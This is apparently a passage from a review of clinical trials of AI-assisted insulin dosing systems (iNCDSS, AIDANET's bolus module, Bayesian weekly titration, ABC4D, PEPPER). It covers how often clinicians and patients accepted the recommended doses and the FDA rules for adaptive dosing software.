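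Unlike RL-DITR, iNCDSS uses supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, its algorithm is XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It was meant to mimic how senior doctors adjust insulin, which makes it an example of behaviour cloning, as described earlier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, trained it on 38,406 insulin doses from 3,275 patients, and its RMSE on test data was 1.30 units.

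| Measure | iNCDSS | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 75 | 74 |
| Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Coefficient of variation | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 |

Ying and colleagues set out to show that time in range with iNCDSS was no more than 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day, lower than with the doctors. It was an estimated 2.7 points higher with iNCDSS, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This meets their criterion but doesn't show that iNCDSS was better.

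A system that imitates senior doctors well should do about as well as they do, so the result is unsurprising. It is still much stronger evidence than RL-DITR's because the trial had a comparison group. The system would help most on wards without specialists, but the trial took place entirely in endocrinology departments. It also excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and people due to have surgery.

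A registry record copied by the website Syfrah (2024) describes a 140-patient trial of AI-assisted dosing on general wards, run from the same Shanghai hospital. The record doesn't identify the type of algorithm. The trial was due to finish in May 2026, and no results have been found.

### A learned module inside an existing controller

A University of Virginia trial, registered as NCT06728059, uses reinforcement learning in a narrower role. The university's automated insulin delivery system, AIDANET, is designed to work without meal announcements. Its Bolus Priming System gives extra insulin automatically. According to the registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2024), the existing version of this component uses the last 30 minutes of data. The new version, trained by reinforcement learning, uses three days of glucose and insulin data to find patterns and choose a better dose before meals.

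The researchers planned to enrol 16 adults with type 1 diabetes, who would each use both versions in random order during 18-hour hotel sessions. Each session would run from 6 p.m. to noon, covering dinner and breakfast, and the main outcome would be time in range. Participants would know which version they were using. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a week at home on the standard system before the hotel sessions and a week at home on the new one afterwards, with remote monitoring. The system delivers each bolus without anyone's approval.

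The trial was due to finish on 31 July 2025, but no results have been found, so its effects on time in range, low glucose and severe events are unknown. The registry copy, last updated in May 2025, lists the trial as recruiting.

Even a full set of results would not settle the main safety question. Sixteen people using each version for 18 hours in the hotel adds up to only 12 patient-days per version, plus 112 patient-days at home on the new one. The participants are also at lower risk than many people with type 1 diabetes. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* says the trial excludes anyone who had a seizure or lost consciousness from low blood glucose in the past year. Everyone also needs a companion who lives with them or within about 30 minutes and knows what to do in an emergency.

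Still, this is a cautious way to introduce a learned policy. The existing controller continues to manage insulin between meals, and the learned module handles a task that is hard for a controller that must wait for glucose to rise. Comparing the controller with and without the module also shows what the module adds, which a comparison with a different device would not.

The controller can also correct some of the module's mistakes. For example, the module might give 2 units for a dinner that the person then skips. If their basal rate is 1 unit an hour, the controller can withhold the same amount by stopping basal insulin for two hours. After a mistaken bolus of 6 units, it would need six hours, and glucose could be dangerously low long before then. The protection therefore depends on keeping the learned doses small. A controller tested without the module may also behave differently once the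 module starts adding insulin.

The existing controller has had limited testing in this form. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report a pilot in which six adults used a version of AIDANET for a week. Time in range was 67.7% when it ran without meal announcements, and time below range was 1.6%.

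The Virginia group has since registered a longer trial, lasting eight weeks per person. Power's *AI Bolus Priming for Type 1 Diabetes* describes two weeks on a hybrid closed loop, two on AIDANET and four on AIDANET with a module that learns meal patterns. The listing doesn't specify reinforcement learning or give results.

### Adjusting doses once a week

Other adaptive systems change a person's dose settings weekly instead of choosing an insulin dose every few minutes. They make far fewer decisions, which leaves time for someone to check each one.

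*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected their insulin and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. Both groups used a phone app that calculated boluses and tracked insulin on board. In one group, an algorithm also reviewed the past seven days of glucose data each week and recommended new basal and mealtime settings. It used Bayesian optimisation, which starts from an estimate and revises it as data arrive.

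After 12 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% with the algorithm and 8.5% without it. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.75. Neither group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. HbA1c worsened by at least 0.5 percentage points in 2% of the algorithm group and 21% of the other group, although the researchers chose that comparison after the trial.

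The sensor data, however, showed no difference between the groups in time spent in, above or below range. By the standard conversion, 0.40 points of HbA1c is about 11 mg/dL of average glucose. A trial of this size could miss that change in sensor data, particularly with the older sensors it used. Kobayati and colleagues give much the same explanation. The HbA1c result is credible, but the wide interval means the benefit could be very small.

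By the last week, the algorithm had raised both basal and mealtime settings for 12 of the 42 people, lowered both for 11, and raised one and lowered the other for the remaining 19. Total daily insulin was similar in the two groups.

A University of Virginia algorithm for type 2 diabetes recommends weekly changes to insulin using data from a continuous glucose monitor. *New Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (UVA School of Medicine, 2026) describes a 16-week trial with 30 people. Average time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm. *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (MacKenzie, 2026) reports that it rose from 50.2% to 55.3% for people who adjusted their insulin by checking their own blood sugar.

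The algorithm group gained 16 percentage points more time in range, or almost four hours a day. This is a very large difference, but the algorithm group's doses were based on a continuous monitor and the other group's on self-monitoring, so better data or more frequent adjustments could account for much of the gain. A comparison in which doctors used the same sensor data to adjust doses weekly would separate these effects. The announcement omits figures for lows and severe events, as well as who could override a recommendation, so it can't establish that the extra time in range was safe. DecenTrialz's *The Effect and Safety of a Novel CGM-Based Titration Algorithm* lists Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin, as a collaborating sponsor.

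An older trial had a fairer comparison. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises a 2020 study by Nimri and colleagues in which 108 pump users aged 10 to 21 spent six months having their doses adjusted by either an automated system or doctors. The system was not inferior to the doctors on time in the target range or on avoiding low glucose, and its group had fewer severe adverse events. However, the developers did not fully disclose the algorithm, so outside researchers can't tell exactly what the trial tested.

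### How much randomised evidence exists

Rodrigues and colleagues searched three databases up to July 2026 for randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing and found only seven, including the iNCDSS trial. They rated just one as at low risk of bias and considered the systems too different to combine in a meta-analysis. They don't describe any of the seven as reinforcement learning.

No trial in the review reported severe hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis or any other serious event caused by the dosing system. Rodrigues and colleagues call the safety record favourable but the evidence preliminary. They are right to be cautious, because several trials were too small or short to detect rare harm.

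The evidence that learning improves glucose control is weak. Two of the systems, ABC4D and PEPPER, adjust meal boluses with case-based reasoning, which finds similar past meals and changes the dose based on their outcomes. Each trial compared its system with an ordinary bolus calculator over 12-week periods. In the ABC4D trial of 37 adults, daytime time in range improved by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the ordinary calculator. In the PEPPER trial of 54 adults, time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with the ordinary calculator, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial ended early because a device was discontinued.

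Another trial compared two controllers that respond to exercise. Both used an LSTM to predict low glucose and suspend insulin beforehand. Participants' glucose was in range 71.2% of the time with the controller that adjusted automatically to smartwatch data, and 75.5% with the one that asked users to confirm exercise. It was below range 0.96% and 1.30% of the time, respectively.

The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas shows that a neural network can control a pump in people, at least briefly. The researchers trained the network to copy an existing model predictive controller, using about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's doses. Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original, and time below range was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed about a sixth of the computing time, which is useful in a small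 device. Because the network was a supervised copy, the trial did not test whether a policy can learn to dose better than the controller it came from.

The clearest improvement came from a voice assistant that used dosing rules approved by clinicians rather than learned ones. In a trial with 39 adults with type 2 diabetes, it asked patients for their morning glucose and applied these rules. After eight weeks, 81% of its users had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25% under standard care. Doses changed an average of 7.3 times per person with the assistant and 1.6 times under standard care. Much of the benefit of automated dosing may therefore come from adjusting insulin more often, which doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm.

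The review leaves out the Bayesian trial, published ten months before the review's search ended, and the trial by Nimri and colleagues. Both were larger than most of the trials it includes, and both had favourable results. Adding them would strengthen the case for adaptive dosing in general, but not for reinforcement learning.

### Human override in practice

In most of these trials, a person could refuse the recommended dose. The table shows how often they accepted it.

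| System | Who could refuse | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | Hospital doctor | 90.2% |
| iNCDSS | Hospital doctor | 98.9% |
| Bayesian system | Patient | 91.9% |
| PEPPER | Patient | 87% (median) |
| ABC4D | Patient | 78.7% of meal doses |

Some trials had further checks. In the Bayesian trial, study staff had to approve any change that took a setting more than 30% from its starting value or last approved value. They reviewed 50 such changes and approved all of them without modification. In the iNCDSS trial, a reading below 54 or above 360 mg/dL triggered a review by two independent senior doctors. If the doctors disagreed with the recommended dose, the patient left the study and returned to ordinary care.

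The results therefore reflect decisions by both an algorithm and a human. Doctors rejected only eight of 760 iNCDSS recommendations, but those eight could have included the most dangerous ones, so we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone what would have happened without the doctors. It would help to publish each rejected dose, the reason for rejecting it, and the dose given instead.

High acceptance can also mean that people have stopped checking carefully. A study designed to examine this had eight doctors choose insulin doses for 40 cases with no help, with AI advice, with explained AI advice and with faulty explained advice (Syfrah, 2024). It finished in 2023, but its record contains no results. Patients can also reject advice too often. In the ABC4D trial, they accepted 93.5% of meal doses from the ordinary calculator but only 78.7% from the adaptive one, and this lower acceptance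 may have reduced any benefit from the adaptive calculator.

Human approval is practical for a few injections a day or one change a week, but not for a pump that doses every few minutes, even while the patient is asleep. Trials in which a doctor approves every dose therefore provide little evidence that a policy would be safe on its own.

### What the US regulator requires

In the United States, researchers generally need an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they test an unapproved device that could seriously harm people. An exemption allows a trial to start but doesn't mean that the device works. According to UVA School of Medicine, computer simulation helped win the FDA's approval for the Virginia trial.

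Selling a device requires much more evidence. Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* reports that Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, received an exemption in March 2026 for a system that needs no meal announcements. Its main trial will enrol up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes at up to 40 sites, about 20 times the number of people planned for the Virginia trial.

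Since the FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, federal regulations have had a category called "interoperable automated glycemic controller" for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump. Manufacturers must provide clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic conditions, and test whether people can use the device correctly. They must also show that the software communicates reliably and securely with the sensor and pump, and the device must record important events such as dosing commands. These requirements apply however the manufacturer developed the algorithm, so good simulator results would not exempt a learned policy from clinical testing.

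A later software change can require a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead describe future changes in its application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. According to FDA guidance from December 2024 on AI-enabled devices, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

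This suits a policy that the manufacturer updates occasionally. For example, a company could plan to retrain a bolus module once a year on new data, keeping the same inputs, users and maximum dose. It would set the pass marks in advance, perhaps including a limit on time below range, and release the new version only if that version met them. Extending the module to young children would probably fall outside such a plan and need a new application.

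A policy that keeps learning in one person's pump is harder to fit into a plan. The guidance allows automatic updates and updates that differ between patients, so it doesn't rule out continual learning. But the manufacturer would have to specify in advance what may change and how the software will test each new version before it doses anyone. Such a test is hard to design, given the limits of simulators and old records. Frequent updates could also introduce danger, as they did at first when Fox and colleagues adapted policies to new virtual patients.

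A device can adapt to a person without changing its policy. A network with fixed weights can give different doses as its three-day history changes, and a fixed weekly algorithm can adjust someone's settings within set limits. The manufacturer can test that whole process before release because the rule for responding to new data stays the same. Rodrigues and colleagues note that systems that keep learning raise further problems after sale, such as tracking versions and checking that each remains safe. If every pump had its own weights, a report of severe low blood glucose would concern a version that only one person had used.
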